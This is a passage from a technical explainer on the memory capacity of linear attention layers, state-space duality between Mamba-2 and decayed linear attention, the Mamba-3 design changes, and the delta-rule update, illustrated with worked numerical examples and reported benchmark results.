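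For arbitrary values, the interference vanishes for every stored key only when all the keys are orthogonal to one another. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d such keys, where d is d_k or, with a feature map, the number of features. This is why linear attention is said to store d pairs.

Kohonen (1973) pointed out that recall can be perfect even without orthogonal keys if one chooses the matrix optimally instead of adding up outer products. For example, the keys of the first and third tokens overlap. If we store only these two tokens, the sum of their outer products returns (2.2, 0) and (2.6, 0) for the two keys, but the matrix [[1, 1.75], [0, 0]] returns the correct (1, 0) and (2, 0).

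A query that differs from the key can achieve the same result with the plain sum. If the layer reads the first value with the query (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0), the overlap with k_1 is still 1 and the overlap with k_3 is zero, so the output is exactly (1, 0). The right query depends on which other keys are in the memory, so a fixed projection can produce it only if the set of keys is predictable.

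None of this raises the limit above d. Let the columns of K, Q and V hold the n keys, the n queries and the n values. The outputs are VKᵀQ, and they equal V for every possible V only if KᵀQ is the n × n identity matrix. The identity has rank n and KᵀQ has rank at most d, so this requires n ≤ d. Replacing VKᵀ with another matrix does not help either. In the example, k_3 = 0.6 k_1 + 0.8 k_2, so any matrix that returns the correct values for the first two keys returns (0.6, 0.8) for the third instead of the stored value (2, 0).

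Random keys do worse than this limit. Two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average overlap of zero and an average squared overlap of 1/d. When all values have the same length, the cross terms average out, and the expected squared length of the interference, relative to that of the value, is

(n − 1)/d.

For d = 128, a memory with 13 pairs has a relative error power of about 0.09, so the error is about 30 percent as long as the value. With 129 pairs, the error is as long as the value.

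Positive feature maps increase interference because the overlaps between keys no longer average to zero. If the entries of the keys come from a standard normal distribution, the map elu(x) + 1 from the previous section gives two unrelated keys an average cosine of about 0.7. Two other pairs with unrelated values produce interference almost as large as the signal, however large d is. To avoid this, a layer that uses this map has to learn keys with most entries well below zero. The features of those entries are close to zero, so different keys can have their large features in different coordinates.

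### A test with 20 to 600 pairs

Schlag and colleagues tested whether trained layers run into the limit at d. Each input sequence listed n key-value pairs, with every key and every value appearing once, and ended with one of the keys as a query. The layer had to return the matching value. The keys were learned vectors of length 64, and the values were one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They trained a new model for each n from 20 to 600, in steps of 20, until its loss fell below 0.001 or stopped improving.

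Plain linear attention with the elu(x) + 1 map has 64 features, and its errors began at about 60 pairs. The trained keys were evidently far better than random keys, which would have caused errors with far fewer pairs.

To raise the limit, the same paper proposes a larger feature map, deterministic parameter-free projection (DPFP). It sets negative entries to zero, then multiplies pairs of entries. In two dimensions it has four features, one per quadrant, so keys from different quadrants become orthogonal, but keys from the same quadrant become parallel. For example, (0.6, 0.8) maps to (0.48, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) maps to (0, 0.48, 0, 0). For keys of length 64, three versions of the map produce 128, 256 and 384 features. In each case, errors appeared as n approached the number of features.

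These thresholds follow from the rank argument. With one-hot values, the squared errors over all n queries add up to at least n − d, because a matrix of rank d cannot get any closer to the identity. Schlag and colleagues used half the squared error as their loss, so the average loss cannot fall below ½(1 − d/n) once n exceeds d. For 64 features and 80 pairs, this floor is 0.1, a hundred times their stopping threshold.

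Models using the random features of Choromanski and colleagues, which approximate softmax, never reached zero loss with 64, 128 or 512 features. Schlag and colleagues say the method's main drawback is the variance from random sampling. They drew new random vectors for every training batch, so the model could not adapt its keys to one set. Softmax attention did best overall, although it had trouble converging fully with more than 500 keys.

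The test is strict because it measures how exactly a layer reproduces a vector. Picking the largest entry of the output would be easier. Suppose the keys are distinct unit vectors, each stored with its own one-hot value, and there is no feature map. For the query k_i, the correct entry is k_iᵀk_i = 1, and every other entry is less than 1 because the dot product of two different unit vectors is less than 1. The largest entry is therefore correct for any number of pairs, even with two-dimensional keys on a circle, as long as rounding errors stay smaller than the gaps between entries.

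But one-hot values also make this easy, because each new pair adds a row to the state. With 600 pairs and 64 features, the state has 38,400 entries. A fair count of how many items a layer can pick out must also keep the length of the values fixed.

### Picking the right item from a list

Suppose the keys and values both have dimension d, so the state S is a d × d matrix, and the model has a list of the n candidate values outside the memory. The model computes S k_i and picks the candidate that has the largest dot product with it. If the values all have the same norm, this is the candidate closest in direction to S k_i. A language model does something similar at its output, where it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary and can pick the one with the highest score.

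Most of the theory concerns facts stored in a language model's trained weights, but it also applies to the state of a linear attention layer because the mathematics describes a d × d matrix regardless of when its entries were written. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that if the keys and values are random unit vectors and d² exceeds n by a factor polynomial in log n, the plain sum of their outer products retrieves all n items correctly with high probability. The number of pairs the matrix can store therefore grows almost as fast as its number of entries, d², rather than the key length, d. When they trained linear memories by gradient descent, the largest n stored with at least 99 percent accuracy grew in line with d² ∝ n log n.

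This result depends on the keys overlapping. One-hot keys of length d are orthogonal, but there are only d of them, so the memory can store at most d pairs.

More pairs fit because the interference points in a roughly random direction. Its squared length is about n/d times that of the value, but only the part along a wrong candidate's direction affects that candidate's score, on average a fraction 1/d of the squared length. The interference therefore adds a variance of about n/d² to the score. Overlap between the wrong candidate and the right one, and between their keys, adds two more terms. With d = 128 and 129 pairs, the interference is as long as the value, yet a wrong candidate typically scores about 0.15 above or below zero, while the right one scores about 1.

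Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found how many pairs fit when n and d are large. Their keys and values are random Gaussian vectors with an average squared length of 1. The score of the right candidate is then about 1 plus noise of variance n/d², and the score of a wrong one is noise of the same variance. The gap between them has variance 2n/d², so a given wrong candidate wins with a probability of about exp(−d²/(4n)). There are about n² such comparisons, and all of them come out right once n² exp(−d²/(4n)) is small, which requires

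d² > 8 n log n,

with the natural logarithm. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the plain sum succeeds above this line and state that 8 is the best possible constant for it.

Other matrices can hold four times as much by this measure. Barnfield and colleagues prove that some matrix retrieves every item if d² exceeds 2 n log n by a fixed fraction, and that no matrix does if d² falls short by a fixed fraction. The plain sum already answers typical queries correctly when d² is above this threshold, but it fails for a few whose correct score happens to be low. The proof reserves a small share of the coordinates for additional outer products that raise only the scores of the failing queries.

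Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, used statistical physics to derive the same constants, written as limits on n log n/d² of 1/8 for the plain sum and 1/2 for the best matrix. They found that training reaches the higher limit by moving each correct score just above the largest wrong one, while the wrong scores keep their bell-shaped distribution. For 1,000 candidates, the largest wrong score is about 3.7 standard deviations. In the plain sum, the correct scores are higher on average but vary widely, and the lowest fall below the largest wrong score.

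For d = 128, the two formulas give about 350 pairs for the plain sum and about 1,160 for the best matrix, compared with 128 for exact retrieval. These figures are rough because the formulas hold for large d and convergence is slow. Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained matrices of moderate size store more than the large-d formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction of −3n log log n to the condition on d², which would raise the estimate for the best matrix from 1,160 to about 1,830. For the plain sum, the two smaller terms mentioned above lower the limit at d = 128 to somewhat below 350.

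The plain sum's retrieval accuracy falls gradually once it holds more pairs than its limit. If the scores are roughly Gaussian and all keys and values have length 1, retrieval from a 128 × 128 state is correct for about 86 percent of pairs when it holds 700 and for a little over half when it holds 1,160.

A linear attention layer cannot compute the best matrix, because that matrix depends on all the pairs together, while the layer writes each pair before the next arrives and never revises earlier writes. The limit for the plain sum therefore applies to it when the keys are random. An update that first reads what the memory returns for a key, such as the delta rule, can correct some of the interference as it writes.

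A matrix of half the full rank can store almost as much as a full-rank one. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated the limit on n log n/d² for matrices whose rank is a fraction of d. It falls from 0.50 at full rank to 0.46 at half and 0.31 at a quarter. They proved that memories of these ranks can reach the limits. Whether a low-rank memory could exceed them is still open, except in a simplified version of the problem where each key has its own list of candidates.

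### Shortlists and shared values

The factor log n comes from requiring every right item to beat its strongest competitor. Barnfield and colleagues also studied a weaker goal, in which the right item only has to rank near the top. This might be enough when later layers refine the result. Under this goal, the number of pairs can grow in proportion to d². If the right item must rank in the top tenth of all candidates, their formula gives a critical load of about 0.246 d², or about 4,000 pairs at d = 128. For the top hundredth, it gives about 2,000 pairs. Below the critical load, a suitably trained matrix ranks the right item high enough for all but a vanishing fraction of keys.

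These counts assume that every key has its own value. Nichani and colleagues warn that the capacity can drop to about d when several keys share a value. The extreme case of only two possible values, u and w, shows why. The memory returns the correct value for a key k when (u − w)ᵀS k has the correct sign. This sign depends on S only through the vector Sᵀ(u − w), which has d entries, so the d² entries of the matrix act as a single linear classifier with d weights. Values in real text may well repeat, since the same word can occur many times in one context.

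The values must also have similar lengths. In the running example, v_3 = (2, 0) is twice as long as the others and points in the same direction as v_1. The memory returns (2.2, 0), (1.6, 1) and (2.6, 0.8) for the three keys. Of the three candidate values, v_3 has the largest dot product with each output and is also the nearest to it by distance. With three pairs in two dimensions, choosing from a list of candidates therefore still fails to recover the first two values.

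In a trained model, a linear attention layer usually passes its output to further layers, which may or may not act like a choice from a list. So neither d nor d² directly predicts how well the model performs, and results on real tasks do not closely follow the retrieval test. Schlag and colleagues also compared the feature maps on English-to-German translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Softmax attention scored 27.7, and plain linear attention with 64 features scored 26.8. DPFP, which did very well at retrieval, scored 27.1 with 512 features. Random features, which never retrieved perfectly, matched softmax at 27.7 with 512 features but scored only 24.4 with 64.

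Their language models on WikiText-103 stored far more tokens than they could retrieve exactly. The smaller model had 16 features per head and read 256 tokens at a time, 16 times as many as it could store exactly. The larger model had 32 features per head and read 384 tokens at a time. Both models' perplexities were still only about 12 percent above those of the matching softmax models. The breakdown over whole articles came when thousands of tokens were stored in the same 32 dimensions.

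## State-space duality: a decaying state and its masked attention form

A matrix that only adds new pairs keeps every old pair at full strength, so interference grows with the length of the text. The simplest remedy is to shrink the old matrix before each write:

S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ,

where a_t is a single number between 0 and 1. The layer still has an exact attention form, in which the decay becomes a mask over pairs of tokens. It is also a state-space model, and Dao and Gu call the correspondence between the two forms structured state-space duality.

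### Unrolling the decay

Substituting the update into itself gives

S_t = Σ_{s≤t} (a_t a_{t-1} ⋯ a_{s+1}) v_s k_sᵀ,

so each stored pair shrinks once for every token that follows it. Multiplying by the query turns this into a sum over past tokens:

o_t = Σ_{s≤t} L_{t,s} (q_tᵀk_s) v_s, where L_{t,s} = a_t a_{t-1} ⋯ a_{s+1}.

For s = t the product is empty, so the diagonal entries of L are 1. The entries for future tokens are zero. This lower-triangular matrix L is the decay mask. If the rows of Q, K, V and Y hold the queries, keys, values and outputs, the whole layer is

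Y = (L ∘ QKᵀ)V,

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. When every a_t is 1, L is the ordinary causal mask and the layer is plain linear attention.

With a decay of 0.5 at every step, the mask for the three-token example is

L = [[1, 0, 0], [0.5, 1, 0], [0.25, 0.5, 1]].

The query (1, 0) at step 3 has scores of 1, 0 and 0.6. Multiplying them by the last row of the mask gives weights of 0.25, 0 and 0.6, so the output is 0.25 · (1, 0) + 0.6 · (2, 0) = (1.45, 0). On the recurrent route, the states are

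S_1 = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], S_2 = [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]], S_3 = [[1.45, 1.6], [0, 0.5]],

and the first column of S_3 is (1.45, 0) again.

Without decay the output was (2.2, 0), of which 1 came from the matching first token and 1.2 was interference from the third. The decay cuts the match to 0.25 and leaves the interference unchanged, so it makes retrieval worse for this query. It helps queries that look for recent tokens. For random keys and values of equal length, the interference power without decay was (n − 1)/d, which grows without limit as n increases. With a constant decay a, the average interference power when retrieving the newest pair never exceeds a²/((1 − a²)d). For a = 0.99 and d = 128 this bound is 0.38, so the error is about 62 percent as long as the value, however long the text. But a pair stored 100 steps earlier has shrunk to 37 percent, and the error is about 1.7 times as long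 as what remains of it.

Decay also makes token order matter. Swapping the first two tokens here changes the output from (1.45, 0) to (1.7, 0). Dao and Gu therefore regard the mask as a replacement for position embeddings, which transformers add to mark each token's position. In their models a_t depends on the current token, so the layer can keep its memory through one stretch of text and drop it at another. Setting a_t to zero empties the matrix, which allows training on several unrelated texts joined into one sequence.

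A scalar decay can be absorbed into the keys and queries. Let P_1 = 1 and P_t = a_2 a_3 ⋯ a_t. If no decay is zero, L_{t,s} = P_t/P_s, so plain linear attention with queries P_t q_t and keys k_s/P_s gives the same outputs. In the example, the keys become k_1, 2k_2 and 4k_3, the query becomes (0.25, 0), and the output is still (1.45, 0). This works in exact arithmetic, but on a computer 1/P_s soon overflows. At a decay of 0.5, it exceeds the largest single-precision number by step 129. Dao and Gu's code avoids this by summing the logarithms of the decays and exponentiating only the differences between these sums, which gives mask entries that never exceed 1.

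### Queries, keys and values under other names

In an SSM with the update h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t and the readout y_t = C_tᵀ h_t, suppose that A_t multiplies every entry of the state by the same number a_t. For P input channels, the N × P state matrix then has the update

H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + B_t x_tᵀ,

where x_t now holds the inputs of all P channels. This is the decayed linear attention update with its matrix transposed, and the rest of the dictionary follows:

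| State-space model | Linear attention with decay |
|---|---|
| C_t | query q_t |
| B_t | key k_t |
| x_t | value v_t |
| products of the a_t | decay mask L |
| state size N | key length d_k |
| number of channels P | value length d_v |
| H_t | S_tᵀ |

SSM papers derive these quantities from a continuous-time system, which adds a step size Δ_t. Mamba-2 computes Δ_t from each token. The decay is exp(Δ_t A) for a negative number A, and the write is Δ_t B_t x_tᵀ, so the key is Δ_t B_t. With A = −1, a step of 0.1 gives a decay of 0.90 and a write strength of 0.1, while a step of 1 gives a decay of 0.37 and a write strength of 1. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade in which a large step makes the state decay faster and gives the current token more weight. RetNet's constant decay is not linked to write strength, because its write factor is always 1. *Chimera* (2025)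 writes linear attention, RetNet and Mamba-2 as one formula with separate decay and write factors.

The dictionary suggests new designs, and Dao and Gu tested several. Transformers often let many query heads share one key and one value to shrink the cache. Mamba shares B and C across all input channels, so in attention terms, many values share one key and one query. Dao and Gu trained models of about 126 million parameters with each pattern, keeping the total state size the same. Sharing keys and queries gave a perplexity of 11.66. Sharing keys and values, which helps when the cache grows with the sequence, did worse with a fixed-size state, at 12.62.

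Feature maps from the linear attention literature did not clearly improve results. Perplexity was 11.58 without any map and 12.21 with the positive random features of Choromanski and colleagues. Adding a normaliser made most variants unstable. Dao and Gu note that these methods are meant to approximate softmax attention without a decay mask, so there was little reason to expect them to help here.

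### Semiseparable matrices

For one input channel, the state after token j consists of N numbers, and the tokens up to j can affect later outputs only through those numbers. This restricts the T × T matrix M that turns the inputs of the channel into its outputs. Its entry for output t and input s is C_tᵀ A_t ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s. For s ≤ j ≤ t, the entry splits at j:

M_{t,s} = (C_tᵀ A_t ⋯ A_{j+1}) (A_j ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s).

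The left factor is a row of N numbers that depends on t but not on s, and the right factor is a column of N numbers that depends on s but not on t. The block of M that links inputs up to step j to outputs from step j onwards is therefore the product of a matrix with N columns and a matrix with N rows, so its rank is at most N. A lower-triangular matrix is semiseparable of order N if every block on or below its diagonal has rank at most N.

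The decay mask has order 1. For four tokens and a decay of 0.5, the block with rows 3 and 4 and columns 1 and 2 is [[0.25, 0.5], [0.125, 0.25]], which has rank 1 because the second row is half the first. The whole mask still has full rank, since it has ones on the diagonal and zeros above it. Likewise, the matrix M for a text of 4,096 tokens can have rank 4,096 even if N is 128, because N limits the rank only of the blocks that connect earlier inputs with later outputs.

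Softmax attention can violate the bound. In the earlier example with queries and keys 0, 1, …, T − 1, the blocks of exponentiated scores exp(ts) below the diagonal also have full rank, and dividing each row by its sum does not change their rank. An exact linear recurrence for these weights would therefore need a state that grows with the length of the text.

Dao and Gu's theorem states that an SSM with state size N is identical to multiplication by a semiseparable matrix of order N. The argument above proves that every such SSM gives such a matrix. For the converse, they rely on the known result that every semiseparable matrix of order N comes from some choice of A_t, B_t and C_t. That choice may need a general N × N transition at each step, so models with a single decay can produce only some of these matrices. The theorem also applies to the matrix for one given text, and in a model whose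 parameters depend on its input, the matrix changes with the text.

Any fast algorithm for these matrices is then an algorithm for SSMs. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, a blog post on the paper, traces a new efficiency bound to known results about semiseparable matrices. After preprocessing, any SSM with state size N can process T tokens in time proportional to TN, even if each transition matrix has N² entries. The same theory implies that adding the outputs of two SSMs with state sizes N and N′, or feeding one into the other with no nonlinear step between them, gives an SSM with state size at most N + N′.

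### Which attention layers have a fast recurrence

Dao and Gu write in their introduction that any kernel attention method (one whose scores are dot products of transformed queries and keys) with a fast recurrent form must be an SSM. The theorem behind this sentence has narrower conditions. It covers layers of the form (L ∘ QKᵀ)V, where L can be any matrix that permits fast multiplication. It also assumes that L computes each output from the current input and the last k outputs:

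y_t = μ_t x_t + ℓ_{t,1} y_{t-1} + ⋯ + ℓ_{t,k} y_{t-k},

for some fixed k. Moving the earlier outputs to the left-hand side gives a banded matrix, with k + 1 nonzero diagonals, multiplied by y. So L is the inverse of a banded matrix, apart from a scaling of its columns, and such inverses are semiseparable. For k = 1 and μ_t = 1, the banded matrix has ones on the diagonal and −a_t just below, and its inverse is the decay mask.

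The restriction to the last k outputs matters little, because the block argument already covers every linear recurrence with a fixed-size state. The meaning of "fast" matters more, because Dao and Gu's definition also admits masks that depend only on the distance between two tokens, and some of these are fast to train without being recurrent. One example is L_{t,s} = 1/(t − s + 1), under which old tokens fade slowly. Multiplying by this matrix with a Fourier transform takes much less than quadratic time, but the matrix's blocks below the diagonal have full rank, so no fixed-size linear state reproduces it exactly. The claim therefore holds for layers that do a constant amount of work per generated token, but not for every layer with subquadratic training.

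### Quadratic inside chunks, recurrent between them

The low-rank blocks also lead to Dao and Gu's training algorithm, which combines the hardware-friendly quadratic form with the linear-time recurrence. For nine tokens in chunks of three, M splits into three blocks on the diagonal, each a small masked attention problem, and three below it. Each block below the diagonal factors through the state, so the algorithm never has to form it explicitly.

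1. Within each chunk, compute the outputs by masked attention as if the text began there.
2. For each chunk, compute the state that it would produce from an empty start.
3. Go through the chunks in order, decaying the incoming state across each chunk and adding the chunk's own state.
4. Read the incoming state with each query in the chunk, decayed up to that position, and add the results to the outputs from step 1.

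Only step 3 is sequential, and it takes one step per chunk instead of one per token.

We can illustrate this by adding a fourth token to the running example, with key (1, 0), value (0, 1) and query (1, 0), and using chunks of two tokens with a decay of 0.5. The first chunk ends with the state S_2 = [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. Within the second chunk, masked attention gives (1.2, 0) at step 3 and 0.5 · 0.6 · (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (0.6, 1) at step 4. The incoming state contributes 0.5 · S_2 q_3 = (0.25, 0) at step 3 and 0.25 · S_2 q_4 = (0.125, 0) at step 4. The summed outputs are (1.45, 0) at step 3, as before, and (0.725, 1) at step 4.

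The second chunk on its own would end with the state [[0.6, 0.8], [1, 0]]. Adding the decayed incoming state, 0.25 · S_2, gives [[0.725, 0.8], [1, 0.25]], which matches S_4 from the ordinary recurrence. Several processors can divide a long text in the same way, and each needs to pass on only a state.

If the chunk length, state size and value length all equal N, the algorithm takes about 8TN² operations for T tokens, by Lahoti and colleagues' count. Treating the whole text as one chunk would take about 4T²N. With N = 64, that is 16 times as many operations at 2,048 tokens and 128 times as many at 16,384.

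The measured speedups were much smaller. In 2024, Dao and Gu's implementation matched the speed of FlashAttention-2 at about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. It was two to eight times as fast as the scan that Mamba-1 used for its recurrence. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, point out that this last figure was measured on a single layer with a state size of 64, running on one A100 processor, so it is not the speedup of a complete model. Dao and Gu warn that a complete Mamba-2 model may train more slowly than a transformer at short lengths such as 2,000 tokens, because half of a transformer's layers are feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and run very efficiently.

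In a 2026 benchmark, Lahoti and colleagues compared Mamba-2 with Llama-3.2-1B, a small transformer running on optimised software, and found that the faster model depended on the task. The transformer processed a 16,384-token prompt in three quarters of Mamba-2's time. When the models also had to generate another 16,384 tokens, the transformer took 6.6 times as long as Mamba-2 because it had to reread a growing cache at every step.

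### From one constant to a rate for every entry

The main linear attention and SSM designs differ in how many decay rates they have and whether those rates depend on the input.

| Model | Decay | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 1 for every past token |
| RetNet | a constant γ | γ^(t−s) |
| Gated linear attention | one rate per key entry, set by the token | one mask per key entry |
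| Mamba-1 | one rate per state entry, set by the token | one mask per state entry |
| Mamba-2 | one rate per head, set by the token | one mask per head |
| Mamba-3 | as in Mamba-2, plus rotations | one mask per head, with an extra band |

In the notation used here, each key entry corresponds to a column of S_t, or to a row in papers that transpose the state. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) treats each entry of the state matrix as a separate scalar memory, which lets one definition cover linear attention, RetNet, gated linear attention and scalar-decay SSMs.

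Separate rates make a layer more flexible but complicate its attention form. With one mask, a processor can compute all the scores QKᵀ in a single matrix multiplication and then apply the mask. With a mask for each of 128 key entries, every score is a sum of 128 products, each with its own decay, and this shortcut no longer works. That is why Mamba-2 gave up the separate rates of Mamba-1. (How far the equivalence extends to such transitions is a question for a later section.)

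A Mamba-1 layer first projects each token to a wider vector x and mixes it with the previous few tokens in a short convolution. It then computes Δ, B and C from the result, runs the recurrence, and multiplies the output by a token-dependent gate. Each channel of x has its own decay rates. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads of 64 or 128 and computes x, B, C and the decay side by side from the layer's input, as attention does with queries, keys and values. This halves how often processors sharing a layer must exchange data. Mamba-2 also normalises the output, because larger models had become unstable. In a test with about 126 million parameters, the new layout and the normalisation together lowered perplexity from 11.76 to 11.49.

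The simpler decay did not make the models worse overall. Dao and Gu trained a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on 300 billion tokens. Its perplexity was 6.09, compared with 6.22 for a Mamba-1 model of about the same size. Its average accuracy on seven standard tasks was 60.2 percent, compared with 59.9 percent for Mamba-1 and 58.3 percent for Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the same data.

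State size may be part of the explanation, since the chunked algorithm makes it practical to use states eight times as large. Lahoti and colleagues write that Mamba-2 does worse than Mamba-1 when both use the same resources at inference. But in a recall test with many key-value pairs, Mamba-2 was clearly better even when both had a state size of 16, and Dao and Gu say they do not know which change was responsible. Larger states of 64 and 256 improved its recall further, as expected from the capacity results in the previous section.

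*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) stresses that duality is an algebraic equivalence and gives no guarantee about how to allocate layers for a task. The evidence on how many softmax layers a hybrid model needs comes from experiments. In 48-layer models with 350 million parameters, Dao and Gu measured a perplexity of 8.60 for pure Mamba-2 and 8.68 for a transformer. Replacing six of the Mamba-2 layers with attention gave 8.26, the best result, while replacing half of them gave 8.50.

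### Mamba-3: writing two tokens at once

Lahoti and colleagues released Mamba-3 in March 2026. They argue that its changes follow naturally from the state-space view and would be hard to motivate by viewing the layer as an associative memory. Each change can still be interpreted in terms of attention.

A continuous-time system receives input throughout the interval between two tokens, so an exact update would contain an integral over that interval. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 approximate the integral by the input at its end. (The Mamba-1 paper describes a more exact rule, but the released code used this one.) Mamba-3 uses both ends:

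S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + β_t v_{t-1} k_{t-1}ᵀ + γ_t v_t k_tᵀ,

with β_t = (1 − λ_t) Δ_t a_t and γ_t = λ_t Δ_t. Each token sets its own λ_t between 0 and 1. At λ_t = 1 the middle term vanishes and the update is Mamba-2's.

Unrolling this gives a mask that is the product of two matrices. One is the decay mask. The other has γ_t on its diagonal and β_t just below, so it mixes each write with the one before. With a decay of 0.5, Δ = 1 and λ = 0.5 throughout, γ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, and the combined mask for three tokens is

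L = [[0.5, 0, 0], [0.5, 0.5, 0], [0.25, 0.5, 0.5]].

Only the diagonal differs from the earlier mask. The third token now counts half as much when it arrives, so the output for the query (1, 0) falls from (1.45, 0) to (0.85, 0).

This is a general pattern for constant parameters. The two-point write is more useful when λ varies, because each token can then change how strongly its predecessor remains in memory. For example, the mask entry for the second token would be 0.25 if the third token's λ_3 were 1, and 0.75 if it were 0.

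The new mask is not semiseparable of order 1, because its block with rows 2 and 3 and columns 1 and 2, [[0.5, 0.5], [0.25, 0.5]], has rank 2. The same block of the decay mask has rank 1. In recurrent form, the layer has to store the previous key and value in addition to its matrix state.

The two-point write improves perplexity only slightly. In models with 440 million parameters, Mamba-3 had a perplexity of 15.72, compared with 15.81 when λ was fixed at 1. Fixing λ at 0.5, which approximates the integral most accurately, gave 15.76, so numerical accuracy does not seem to be the main benefit. Mamba-3 also adds a trained constant vector to B and another to C. These had a larger effect, since removing them raised perplexity to 16.49. In attention terms, constant vectors in the keys and queries give every past token a base score that does not depend on its content, which Lahoti and colleagues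 suggest acts like a convolution. With both changes, Mamba-3 no longer needs the short convolution used in earlier models, and adding it back raised perplexity slightly, to 15.85.

### Mamba-3: rotating the state

A decay between 0 and 1 can shrink a stored pair but never reverse its sign. Mamba-3 also rotates the state. It groups the key entries into pairs and turns each pair by an angle that depends on the token, which is equivalent to giving the state complex-valued decays. If R_t is the matrix of these rotations, the score between tokens t and s becomes

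q_tᵀ R_t R_{t-1} ⋯ R_{s+1} k_s.

Because the angles of these rotations add up, the model can rotate each key and query by the total angle up to its position and then compute an ordinary dot product. This moves the rotations into Q and K, so the decay mask stays real. Many transformers do something similar with rotary position embeddings, but those angles depend only on position, while Mamba-3's depend on the content of the text.

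Suppose the third token in the running example rotates the state by 180 degrees. With a decay of 0.5 and the ordinary one-point write, the last row of the mask is in effect −0.25, −0.5 and 1. The output becomes −0.25 · (1, 0) + 0.6 · (2, 0) = (0.95, 0).

Half turns are enough to solve the parity task, in which a model must tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If the state makes a half turn at every 1 and stays still at every 0, it points in its original direction after an even number of ones and in the opposite direction after an odd number. Lahoti and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 160 symbols and tested them at 256. On a scale where chance is about zero and a perfect score is 100, Mamba-3 scored 100, Mamba-2 scored 0.9, and Mamba-3 with ordinary rotary embeddings scored 1.6. Rotation therefore helped only when the angles depended on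 the input.

On arithmetic with a small modulus, Mamba-3 scored 98.5 without brackets and 87.8 with them. Mamba-2 scored 47.8 and 0.9, so it learned part of the easier task. A version of Gated DeltaNet, which uses a different kind of transition from Mamba-3, scored higher on both, at 99.3 and 93.5.

### Mamba-3: wider writes and overall results

Lahoti and colleagues estimate that generating a token takes about 2.5 operations per byte of data moved, while an H100 processor can carry out about 295. Their optional multi-input version of Mamba-3 uses some of this idle capacity. Each token writes four key-value pairs and reads with four queries, while the state stays the same size. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the recurrent layers' code took 0.179 milliseconds per generation step, compared with 0.156 for standard Mamba-3 and 0.203 for Mamba-2. The slowdown is mainly in training, where the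 corresponding code runs about half as fast.

At 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, average accuracy on standard language tasks was 55.4 percent for a transformer, 55.7 for Mamba-2 and 55.8 for Gated DeltaNet. Standard Mamba-3 reached 56.4, and the multi-input version 57.6. Mamba-3 also matched Mamba-2's perplexity with half the state size.

Mamba-3's better updates did not close the gap with the transformer in retrieval. On a test of extracting facts from US Food and Drug Administration documents, the transformer scored 58.4 percent, Mamba-2 scored 23.7, standard Mamba-3 scored 23.4, and the multi-input version of Mamba-3 scored 29.3. A hybrid with one softmax attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 65.9 percent.

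## The delta rule and what transition matrices reveal

Decay in a Mamba-2 layer weakens every stored pair by the same factor, including pairs the model still needs. The delta rule changes the value under one key instead. It reads what the memory returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

S_t = S_{t-1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t-1} k_t) k_tᵀ.

The layer computes the write strength β_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If keys have length 1, β_t = 1 replaces the old value with the new one, β_t = 0 leaves the memory unchanged, and β_t = 0.5 stores the average of the old and new values.

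### One gradient step on the retrieval error

For a matrix S, the squared error in retrieving v_t is ½‖v_t − S k_t‖². Its gradient with respect to S is −(v_t − S k_t) k_tᵀ, so one gradient descent step of size β_t from S_{t-1} is the delta rule. Plain addition is also a gradient step, but on the loss −v_tᵀ S k_t, which has no minimum. If the same pair arrives ten times, an additive memory returns ten times the value. With β = 1, the delta rule stores the pair the first time, and the error and the update are both zero for the repeats.

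Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, treat sequence layers as regressions that a model fits to its key-value pairs while it reads. They note that the delta rule has long been known in signal processing as the Widrow-Hoff or least mean squares rule. For a key of any length, the step size 1/‖k_t‖² gives the smallest change to the matrix that makes it return v_t exactly for k_t. Most current models scale their keys to length 1, so this step size is 1.

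In the three-token example, the first two keys are orthogonal, so with β = 1 the delta rule stores them just as addition does, and S_2 is the identity. For the third key the memory returns (0.6, 0.8). The correct value is (2, 0), the error is (1.4, −0.8), and writing it under k_3 gives

S_3 = [[1.84, 1.12], [−0.48, 0.36]].

Key 3 now returns exactly (2, 0), whereas plain addition returned (2.6, 0.8). But key 1 returns (1.84, −0.48) instead of (1, 0), and key 2 returns (1.12, 0.36) instead of (0, 1). Correcting one pair disturbs every other pair whose key overlaps with the corrected pair's key. The disturbance is the error vector times the overlap, so it is smaller than under addition whenever the error is shorter than the new value, as it is here, where the error has length 1.61 and the new value has length 2.

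Over the three keys, the squared errors add up to 5.0 for addition and 2.6 for the delta rule. The best possible 2 × 2 matrix, which least-squares regression finds, brings them down to 1.3. Wang and colleagues show that this matrix requires inverting KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys, and that linear attention amounts to pretending that KKᵀ is the identity. The delta rule avoids the inversion but generally misses the optimum. (In this example, β = 0.5 at the third token happens to reach it, at the price of key 3 returning only (1.3, 0.4).)

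Collecting the terms that contain S_{t-1} gives the form that the rest of this section uses:

S_t = S_{t-1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

The transition matrix is the identity for plain linear attention and a number times the identity for Mamba-2. For the delta rule it is A_t = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ, which is the first of the three to mix the columns of the state.

### The first delta-rule language models

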